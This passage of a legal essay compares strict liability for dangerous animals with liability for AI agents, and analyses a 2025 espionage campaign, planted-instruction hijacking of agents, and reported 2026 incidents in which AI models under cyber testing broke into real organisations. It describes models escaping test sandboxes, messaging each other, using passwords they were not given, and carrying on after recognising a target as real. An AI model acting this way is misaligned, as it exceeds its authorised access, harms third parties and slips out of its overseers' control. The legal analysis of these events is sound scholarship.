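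Courts classify animals by kind, not individually. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), the Court of Appeal held that a camel was a domestic animal because people everywhere have trained camels for their own use. Hector, the tiger in the Alberta case, had arrived at a game farm as a 15-pound kitten, shared his enclosure with a Labrador and never attacked anyone until he mauled an employee who opened the gate one night. The farm's lawyer still accepted that Hector was inherently dangerous and that the farm would have been strictly liable if he had escaped.

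The UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* replaced the old rules in England and Wales. A species is dangerous under the Act if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. (A camel would now meet the first condition.) The keeper is liable even if he took every precaution and did not know that the species was dangerous. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces in part, has a similar rule in section 22 for kinds of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained.

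The English and American rules differ more on domestic animals. Under section 23 of the *Restatement*, an owner is strictly liable for harm caused by his animal's dangerous tendencies if they are "abnormal for the animal's category" and he knows or has reason to know of them. The Animals Act covers both abnormal characteristics and those that a species normally shows only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".

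Those words mattered in the House of Lords case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something terrified three horses in Devon one night, and they broke through two fences and fled for about a mile to a main road, where one of them hit a car and seriously injured the driver. The trial judge found nothing wrong with the fencing, so the owners had not been negligent. But horses do not normally bolt, any horse may do so if something frightens it badly enough, and the owners knew this. A majority of the Law Lords therefore held them strictly liable.

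In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a Washington Court of Appeals case, a friend's ram knocked down an 82-year-old farmer and kept butting him, breaking five of his ribs. The friend had chosen the ram as the friendliest of three. The farmer refused to accuse him of negligence and instead asked the court to make all ram owners strictly liable, arguing that everybody knows rams are dangerous. The court declined, reasoning that a dangerous temper is normal in rams and that the law has long tolerated it because farmers need rams for breeding. Owners must take more care with rams than with ewes, but they are liable only if they fail to do so.

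### The keeper's defences

A keeper in England is not liable for damage that is wholly the victim's own fault, such as a bite from a police dog that the victim has just kicked. Nor is he liable to someone who voluntarily accepted the risk, as a rider may do by mounting a horse she knows bucks. Employees are not treated as accepting the ordinary risks of their jobs. A keeper is also not liable to a trespasser, unless he kept the animal as a guard and it was unreasonable to do so. If the victim was only partly to blame, courts in both countries can reduce the damages.

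Under the Animals Act, it is no defence that a third party provoked the animal. In version D of the debt-collection case, an outsider plants instructions that lead the firm's AI agent into the telephone company's records. If deployers were liable on the same terms as the circus, the firm could not escape liability by blaming the outsider, just as the circus could not escape it by blaming the person who brought in the dog. It would not help the firm to have told the agent to ignore strangers' instructions either, because the circus was liable even though it had banned dogs.

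The Act also makes it hard to avoid being a keeper. Rutherford (2020) notes in *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* that someone who abandons a dog remains its keeper until somebody else takes it on. But a farmer who let horses graze on his land for £8 a week was not their keeper, because he never handled them. If the same approach applied to AI agents, a firm that forgot to switch one off would still answer for it, but a company that only rented out the computers would not. A parent cannot avoid being a keeper by making a child the dog's owner, because the head of the household is a keeper too. The law would need a similar rule to stop deployers from assigning their agents to a subsidiary with no money.

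### Ordering the dog to attack

Someone who orders his dog to bite a neighbour is in a different position from someone whose dog bites by surprise. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* gives the first dog as an example of an innocent agent in criminal law. In tort, setting a dog on someone can be battery, according to *Animals*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press. It makes no difference whether the breed is dangerous or the dog has bitten before, because the owner is liable for what he did himself.

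Version A, in which the manager orders the break-in, is a case of this kind. The rules on dangerous animals matter for versions B, C and D, in which nobody at the firm gives that order.

### Is an AI agent a tiger or a dog?

If the law treated AI agents like tigers, the firm in version C would have to pay even though nobody there expected the break-in. A lawyer has compared AI models to a tiger in an unlocked cage, though a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if he locked the cage.

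It is not obvious that AI systems belong with tigers. The class is far too broad, since it includes spam filters and chess programs. Even agents that can log in to other people's systems mostly do useful office work. They resemble Rutherford's example of the kangaroo, which is generally docile, attacks in certain circumstances and causes such a wide range of injuries that lawyers can argue about whether severe damage is likely. But Lord Esher's reason for trusting domestic animals does not apply to AI agents. People have lived with sheep for thousands of years, whereas a firm may replace its AI model several times in one year, and its experience with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

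A legislature could define the dangerous class by what an agent can access instead of by which model runs it. The class would include agents with open access to the internet and a store of passwords, but not agents confined to the firm's own files. Deployers would then have a reason to restrict access, because doing so would take their agents out of the class. A tiger's owner has no such option, because a tiger remains in the dangerous class even when caged.

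*The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003) suggests that strict liability is fair when keepers can control a risk much better than potential victims can, as with exotic animals that the public knows little about. The relationship between the debt-collection firm and the telephone company fits this description fairly well. The telephone company should protect its passwords, but it cannot limit an agent that it does not know exists.

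However, neither country's animal rules would help the telephone company much as they stand. Sections 22 and 23 of the *Restatement* cover only physical harm, and the Animals Act covers injury to people and damage to property. An agent that copies out addresses causes none of these. A legislature that wanted to use the model for AI agents would have to extend it to other kinds of loss.

### When a safety test counts as knowledge

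If AI agents belong with dogs and horses instead, the question is what the deployer knew. Suppose the developer publishes a test report in which the model, when it could not otherwise finish a task, used passwords it had not been given in three trials out of a hundred. A deployer who has read the report knows of the tendency. The evidence is in one respect better than a dog's history of biting, because every copy of the model is the same, so a test of one copy is informative about all of them. (The deployer may reply that its own agent has different permissions and instructions.)

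A deployer who never opened the developer's report is in a better position in England than in America. Under the *Restatement*, having reason to know is enough, and a warning in the report probably gives him that reason. English courts require actual knowledge, and Rutherford cites *Hunt v Wallis* for the rule that what the keeper ought to have known is not enough. But the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal counts as the keeper's. By analogy, if the engineer who runs the agent has read the report, the firm counts as knowing what it contains, even if the manager has never heard of it.

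In English law, a keeper's general knowledge of how such animals behave can also be enough for liability. In *Welsh v Stokes* a horse with no record of rearing reared and injured its rider, and the keeper was liable because he knew that horses in general may rear in some circumstances. On the same reasoning, a deployer who knows that AI agents in general sometimes use stray passwords when they get stuck could be liable even if his own agent has never done it. That could make the manager in version B liable, and perhaps the firm in version C. General knowledge was not enough in *McKenny v Foster*, where a cow separated from her calf climbed a six-bar gate and jumped a cattle grid to get back to it, and caused a fatal road accident. Her owner was not liable because he could expect some agitation but nothing so extreme.

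Oddly, the American rule in section 23 would become harder to use as more models came to share a dangerous tendency. If only one model tends to break into other systems, that tendency is abnormal, and the model's deployers are strictly liable once they have reason to know of it. But if every model does it, the tendency is normal, as a bad temper is in rams, and the telephone company has to prove negligence.

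Any rule that depends on knowledge may discourage people from finding out. A firm that tests its agent and finds that it misuses passwords becomes strictly liable for later break-ins. If the firm runs no tests, the telephone company has to show that a reasonable firm would have run them. The developer faces a similar problem, because a frank test report makes every customer who reads it liable, which a competitor can avoid by keeping its report vague. Testing still helps a firm that would act on the results, because it can block the agent's access and prevent the break-in, but a firm that does not intend to change anything is better off not testing.

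A court or legislature could reduce this problem by presuming that deployers know what the developer has published. Similarly, according to a comment in the *Restatement* that the Washington court quoted, courts might one day impose strict liability for unusually dangerous breeds without asking what the individual owner knew. The presumption would remove the advantage of leaving reports unread, but it would give developers another reason to publish less. Liability for the whole class avoids both problems. The keeper of a tiger gains nothing by staying ignorant of its habits, and anything he learns may help him prevent an attack.

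### Proposals for AI, and objections

Some proposals start from dangerous activities instead of dangerous animals. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* mentions an early suggestion by Cole to apply the rules on "ultra-hazardous activities" to AI systems for which a mistaken input could threaten someone's life, such as those that administer medicine. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, goes much further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous and hold the companies that do this strictly liable. He would also allow punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

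Under section 20 of the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is "not one of common usage". Lewis & Clark Law School's handout gives the example of a farmer who burns straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, about one fire in ten spreads to a neighbour's land. Training a frontier model fits this definition more easily than running an agent in an office, because only a few companies train such models. The argument that using AI agents is uncommon weakens as more firms adopt them.

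The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. The Washington court spared ram owners from it for this reason, since the temper that makes a ram dangerous is inseparable from its value for breeding. Something similar may be true of AI agents, since one that keeps trying other routes when it gets stuck is more useful but also more likely to try somebody else's password. But a firm can block an agent's access to other companies' systems without making it less persistent. The firm's excuse is therefore weaker than the farmer's, though the block may also stop some legitimate work.

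A second objection is that animals, unlike AI agents, do not pursue goals their owners set and mostly cannot follow detailed instructions. Mukherjee and Chang argue that tort law recognises tools under a person's control and people who answer for themselves, and that modern AI is neither. But the differences between animals and agents do not obviously favour deployers. The debt-collection firm got the addresses it had asked for, whereas the circus gained nothing from the stampede. Deployers also have one more way to prevent harm, because they can give their agents instructions, although instructions alone are unreliable.

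The objection has more force on the question of which losses the deployer should pay for. When an elephant flattens a booth, nobody needs to ask whether the elephant did anything wrong. An AI agent that finds a better supplier for its firm also causes a loss, to the old supplier, but no court would want the firm to pay for that. Courts can ignore this issue in animal cases because those cases involve injuries and physical damage. If strict liability extends to financial loss, a court needs some way to tell a break-in from ordinary competition, and the most natural way is to compare the agent with a human employee.

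## Crimes planned through unknowing AI agents and unknowing people

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers, who it believes were backed by the Chinese state, were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The hackers had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, which makes Claude the closest AI counterpart so far to Catherine Michael's nurse, who thought the laudanum was medicine. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

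The hackers chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work of attacking them. In one type of operation, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Claude at times made several requests a second, but it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

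### A tool or an innocent agent?

Whoever gave those approvals knew what Claude was about to do and wanted it done, so a prosecutor with the records would have little trouble proving mens rea. The physical element of the offence is no harder to prove. In England, setting Claude to work would be enough for an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, whether or not Claude counts as an innocent agent.

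The hackers' lie to Claude matters less than a lie to a human intermediary would. A human security tester who knew the truth and did the work anyway would have been guilty, and the hackers might only have been his accessories. Claude would still have been innocent in law if it had known everything and carried on, so the lie affected whether it did the work but not who committed the crime.

The difference between a tool and an innocent agent could matter for offences that the law defines by a bodily act. One is burglary, as in Alldridge's example of a burglar who sends in a robot. If the robot is an innocent agent, the court has to treat its entry as the burglar's. If it is a tool, the prosecution can rely on an old rule that a thief who put a hook through a window to pull something out had entered the building, though it is unclear whether that rule survived the Theft Act 1968. The distinction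 makes little difference for hacking and fraud, which are much more likely crimes for an AI agent. Someone who tells an agent to get money out of strangers with whatever story works is probably guilty of fraud in England even if he never reads the messages, because it is enough to know that a statement might be untrue.

A developer in Anthropic's position is very unlikely to be an accessory. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for American lawyers, explains that an accessory must generally intend to help with the crime, and that knowing about it is not enough. In 2014 prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had offered the pharmacies the same service as everyone else. Managers of the website Backpage, by contrast, were convicted after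 its staff had tailored the service to the crime by editing prostitution advertisements to disguise them. A developer that sells one model to all its customers and bans the hackers it catches is closer to FedEx.

### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models for crimes involving AI. The first, perpetration through another, treats the AI as an innocent agent and fits the espionage campaign well. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the Australian barristers' journal Bar News, points out that this model does not fit an AI that commits an offence because of what it has learned from experience.

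The natural-and-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who work closely with an AI but intend no crime. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* illustrates it with a case from a Japanese motorcycle factory, where a robot classed a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine, killing him. The model borrows from American accomplice law, under which someone who helped with one crime can be convicted of a further crime that naturally followed from it. But that rule applies only to people who knew that some criminal scheme was under way, and the factory's programmers knew of none.

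Bar News compares the model to criminal negligence instead, as in manslaughter by gross carelessness. This is more workable, but it needs no special theory about AI, since existing law already punishes some people who ignore grave dangers. Just Security describes two American cases that show how much a conviction depends on the warnings the defendant had. Ford's executives allegedly knew of a flaw in the Pinto's fuel tank, but a jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide after three people burned to death. Marjorie Knoller had seen her two large dogs threaten people or get out of control about thirty times before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and murder, although the murder conviction went to appeal. A deployer whose agent had repeatedly endangered people would be in a similar position to Knoller, but few office agents put anyone's life at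 risk.

Direct liability means convicting the AI itself. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) argues that most AI systems can tell permitted acts from forbidden ones, and that proving the physical and mental elements of an offence is enough to convict them. For a strict liability offence such as speeding, the physical element alone is enough. Hallevy accepts that this is an odd result, but thinks it inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

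Few lawyers have followed him that far. Coco replies that mens rea requires awareness, which AI lacks. Bar News doubts that anyone could prove an opaque system's mental state to the criminal standard. It also sees no sensible punishment, since software owns nothing with which to pay a fine and has no will to live that would make destruction a threat. Krook adds that punishing one copy achieves little when the user can start another, while punishing the whole model affects every other copy. A conviction would also help deployers blame the AI, much as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

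### When an outsider takes over the agent

In version D of the debt-collection case, an outsider plants text that sends the firm's agent into the telephone company's records. The outsider is the perpetrator, like the employee in *Butt* who fed false figures to an honest bookkeeper. The Computer Misuse Act covers him easily, because the computer he causes to act can be somebody else's and he need not have any particular target in mind. He is therefore guilty even if he left the text on a public web page without knowing whose agent would read it.

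The person who plans such a crime can be hard to punish. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports on the largest recent theft of this kind, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered download, a sham recruitment process and the exchange's own AI tools to reach the devices of the engineers who looked after its wallets. The FBI blamed North Korea, which is unlikely to hand anyone over.

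Binance was the victim of the attack, and it said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by the end of October. In version D the firm is also a victim, since a stranger has misused its agent, but the main loss falls on the telephone company. The firm commits no crime because it has no mens rea. It may still have been careless, for example by letting an agent with access to passwords read any web page.

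The English case *Haynes v Harwood* (1935) is a reasonable guide. A driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street, a boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The van's owners were liable because a careful driver would have guarded against that kind of mischief. By 2026 planted instructions are at least as predictable. But the telephone company still faces a difficulty that the policeman did not, because its loss is purely financial and he was physically hurt.

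If the telephone company overcomes that difficulty, it can generally recover its whole loss from the firm, even though the outsider is far more to blame. The firm could then seek a contribution from the outsider, if it can find him. Deployers therefore have a good reason to restrict what their agents read and which passwords they can access.

A dishonest firm might also falsely claim that an outsider had taken over its agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* describes how defendants have blamed their crimes on Trojans, malicious programs that hide on a computer. A British teenager accused of flooding a computer with traffic said that a Trojan had launched the attack from his machine and then erased itself. The jury could not rule this out. In version A, the manager who ordered the break-in could claim that the agent had been following a hidden instruction. A record of everything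 the agent read would usually settle the question. Without one, the manager gets the benefit of the doubt in a criminal trial, though a civil court may hold the missing record against the firm.

### AI agents that hire people

In his April 2026 paper, Krook reverses the roles, making the AI agent the planner and people the intermediaries. A website called RentAHuman lets AI agents advertise jobs for people. In February 2026 one agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at half past seven with a cold Pepsi. Some users call the site a scam, but an agent with a credit card could also hire people through ordinary freelance platforms.

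Krook worries that an AI agent could divide a crime into harmless-looking jobs. For example, one person might hire a van and another drive it, with neither knowing about the planned bank robbery. Both are helpers who are not guilty because they did not mean to help a robber. They are not innocent agents in the strict sense, because hiring or driving a van is not a crime. But suppose an AI agent sends a courier to collect a laptop from a stranger's porch, and the courier thinks it belongs to the AI agent's user. He is a true innocent agent because he physically carries out the theft.

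The paper's introduction sets out three scenarios: an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction, a user whom nobody can identify, and a team of agents that hires people in turn. The analysis adds a user who deliberately orders a crime and a group of users acting together. Krook's conclusions are as follows:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if they knew |
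| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |
| Agents direct other agents | Liable if they intended a crime | Very unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |
| User orders a crime | Liable | Possibly liable for criminal negligence | Liable if they knew or chose not to know |
| Several users act together | Depends on what each intended | Unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew or chose not to know |

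Krook also includes the AI agent itself, which makes twenty combinations. He counts one with clear liability, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats these figures, but they exaggerate the problem. Five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once in each scenario. The unidentified user is more a problem of detection than of law, since he is as guilty as any other user if he ordered the crime.

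A gap in criminal liability remains when an AI agent goes beyond a lawful instruction and the people it hires suspect nothing. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user and the workers all lack mens rea, and nobody can convict the software that planned the crime.

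There is no gap in responsibility if the human intermediary is guilty. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had called his plan "very wise". Krook thinks that a person who said the same would probably have been an accessory. But Chail was held responsible for his own crime, and the judge found that he had wanted to kill before he talked to the chatbot.

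Teams of agents make it harder to connect a user to what the agents do. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use an AI system's goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. The safety features are the most convincing evidence, because people choose them. An agent's goal of copying a database is much weaker evidence of what the user wanted, particularly if the agent came up with that goal by itself.

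### Krook's account of English law

Parts of Krook's legal analysis are out of date. He writes that a user who orders one crime is also liable for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possible outcome. He cites *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen*, a 1980s case about a robbery with knives that ended in a killing. But in 2016 the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that *Chan Wing-Siu* had misstated the law, and foresight alone has not been enough since. Krook does not mention *Jogee*, although he correctly says elsewhere that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage.

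Neither case quite fits an AI agent, because both concern people who help a guilty perpetrator. If the agent carries out the further crime alone, the court has to ask whether the user himself had the mens rea for that crime. Foresight will sometimes be enough. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, for example, a person can be guilty of recklessly disrupting a computer by an act he knows is unauthorised. A user who orders an agent to steal a company's files, and realises that it may cripple the servers in the process, could be guilty of that offence too.

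Krook also suggests that a user who orders a crime may be guilty of conspiracy. In England conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, so someone whose only partner is an AI agent cannot commit it. Citing a 2006 Law Commission paper, he says that people who help with a crime but do not encourage it are immune if the crime never happens. The Serious Crime Act 2007 largely removed that immunity.

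### Reforms and replies

Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Workers would also have to take reasonable care when an agent hires them. That duty is sensible for someone an agent asks to accept a huge transfer of money, but strict liability would be harsh on a courier, who knows less about the plan than anyone else and cannot inspect it.

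Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to whole societies or essential infrastructure. Krook would also let courts find a company's state of mind in its systems and policies, an approach he takes from Australian law. A court could then call a company reckless for releasing a product without proper tests or safeguards, even if no particular manager was found to have known of the danger. This may be his most useful idea when applied to deployers, because the debt-collection firm could no longer rely on everybody's ignorance if it had arranged its business so that nobody would know.

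He is more doubtful about requiring people to approve what agents do, because an agent takes too many steps for anyone to review and it is often unclear which ones are critical. But the hackers of 2025 managed it by letting Claude work for hours and keeping a few important decisions for themselves, such as when to use a stolen password. A law-abiding deployer could reserve the same decision for a person, who could refuse.

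One reader of a summary that Krook posted online argued that the user in the pyramid scheme example would almost certainly be liable in civil law, which already deals with people who tell employees to make them lots of money. That is too confident for England, where an employer is vicariously liable for a dishonest employee but not for an AI agent. The same reader doubted that anyone could organise much crime through hired strangers without some of them realising. That seems right for a bank robbery, but less so for the theft of a laptop. Another reader thought that an agent could hardly recruit unwitting helpers without first working out how to deceive them. If so, a deployer who reads the agent's records in time may discover the plan.

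Another reader pointed out that users have an incentive to keep their instructions vague so they can deny wanting a crime. Krook agreed that vague instructions would be the main problem. The manager at the debt-collection firm could ask for the addresses by Friday and never ask how the agent got them.

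## The 2026 intrusions: AI agents that broke in without being told to

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had, without being told to, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion was a real instance of version C of the debt-collection case, in which nobody at the firm expects the break-in. By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents.

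OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each task required an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. This didn't improve their scores. Most already had the hidden text but wrongly inferred that OpenAI's scoring required more.

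OpenAI had not given the agents internet access. They got it through flaws in OpenAI's internal software that the company did not know about. But OpenAI had chosen to run the test without the safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but was not running it on this test.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet, though they weren't supposed to be able to do either. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and fixed the flaws it had found, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board. Within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's own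 alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which its model Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had set no limits on where it could look. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environment, which was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that neither knew about the connection until the review.

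In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database of the real company's records. It recognised that its target was real but carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

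In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also revised its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It now found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Recklessness here describes the models' behaviour. A court could not convict Anthropic on that basis, because criminal recklessness depends on which risks people at the company were aware of.

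Meta's incident also happened during a test by Irregular. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and inadvertently given a model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google's model got into three companies' systems in May, again in an exercise where a fictional company shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Google maintains that the incidents did no damage and that the model was not misaligned (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

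It is still unclear what everyone knew about the internet connection. A source told Sabin that tests of this kind typically have internet access, and that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, somebody may have known that the models could get online. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute did know, because it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

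### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Morris worm

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. The leading case on what the intruder must intend, *United States v Morris* (1991), also involved a program that did much more than its author wanted.

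In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak computer network security was, and he released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. He meant it to spread widely without disrupting anyone's work, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy and usually skipped those that did. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven.

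He had badly underestimated how often the worm would query the same computer. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

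A jury convicted Morris under a provision that then covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so the prosecution had to prove he had meant to do harm.

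The appeal court disagreed. The 1984 version of the statute had stated the mental element twice, once for the access and once for what the intruder did next. Congress dropped the second mention in 1986, and the judges concluded that only the access had to be intentional. Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this because he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

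Morris did not choose the individual computers, because the worm found them by itself. By the same reasoning, the manager in version A, who orders the break-in, would be no better off in an American court than in an English one, and he might also be held responsible for damage he did not want.

But Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas the AI companies wanted their models to enter only test machines, so they lacked the one intention that *Morris* requires. The judges quoted a Senate report explaining that Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" for the access element to punish people who clearly intended to enter somebody else's files, not those who stumbled into them by mistake.

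A company that has its model attack a machine set up for the purpose is not trying to commit a crime, so it has no guilty intention to carry over when the model attacks a real machine instead. This distinguishes the intrusions from *Saunders and Archer*, which a prosecutor might cite to argue that the companies ordered an attack that merely hit the wrong target. In that case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and was guilty of murder when their daughter ate it, because he had set out to murder his wife.

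### What officials and former prosecutors have said

On 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 requires the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the hacking statute and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section specifically includes using AI agents to access data unlawfully when somebody later uses the data for a crime.

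Only Congress can create an offence or change the mental element of an existing one; an executive order cannot. Section 4 describes people who use AI to commit a crime, like the manager in version A and the hackers who misled Claude in 2025. The order hardly affects a company whose model breaks in during a test.

Officials have shown little interest in prosecuting such companies. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the intrusions "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. Patel wanted to pursue people who had created models intending to commit a crime, but not people whose lawful models a criminal had altered and passed on. Neither description fits the actual cases, in which lawful companies ran their own models and no criminal was involved. Attorney General Todd Blanche said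 that his department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. The FBI had not announced any investigation by then.

Two former Justice Department lawyers disagreed about the companies' legal exposure. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. He said that if an agent then caused substantial damage to other companies, the department would have to consider making an example of somebody. Kiran Raj, a former senior official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended the break-ins, and expected that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to them.

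On the hacking statute at least, Raj has the better argument. Congress has rewritten the provision used against Morris, and there are now three main offences of damaging a computer:

| What the defendant does | Mental element for the access | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a program or command that causes damage | None, but must knowingly send it | Intention |
| Breaks in and causes damage | Intention | Recklessness |
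| Breaks in and causes damage and loss | Intention | None |

The second offence covers damage caused recklessly, but the prosecution must still prove that the break-in was intentional. A company that tests its agents recklessly, without intending any unauthorised access, commits none of the three offences. Zweiback may have had other statutes in mind, but he did not name one.

Under American law, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. If a human tester at OpenAI had knowingly broken into Hugging Face to get better results, OpenAI might have been guilty. Peterson and Nolette explain in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) why a company would not be guilty under this rule if an AI agent did the same thing. The company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.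 An AI agent is not an employee and has no intent in the sense criminal law requires.

Peterson and Nolette, who defend companies against government enforcement, give the example of a struggling hospital that tells its agent to maximise income without breaking the law. The agent starts overbilling the government. As in the Law Commission's example of the AI system that misled investors, the difficulty is that nobody knew what the agent was doing, and negligence is not enough for the offence.

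They expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, some of which allow double or triple damages. A legislature could also reduce the mental element to negligence, or extend the rule under which executives of food and drug companies can be guilty of minor offences without proof of fault. The best-known defendant under that rule is John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, whom a jury convicted in the 1970s over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court held that an executive with the authority to prevent a violation is guilty if he fails to do so, unless he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250. Extending the rule to AI companies would give their executives a personal reason to check their test environments, but the courts have tolerated the existing rule partly because its penalties are small.

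### Wilful blindness and the second incident

In both America and England, deliberately avoiding learning a fact can count as knowing it. American lawyers call this wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patents without telling him it was a copy. The Court treated the company as knowing about the rival's patent.

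Under *Global-Tech*, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Being aware of a substantial risk is recklessness, which is not enough. The manager in version B has only a general suspicion, and so probably does not meet the first condition.

Anthropic does not come close to meeting either condition. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs may have had no usable internet connection, so the risk in a connected run may have been higher. But according to Anthropic, nobody knew that any runs were connected, and nobody avoided finding out.

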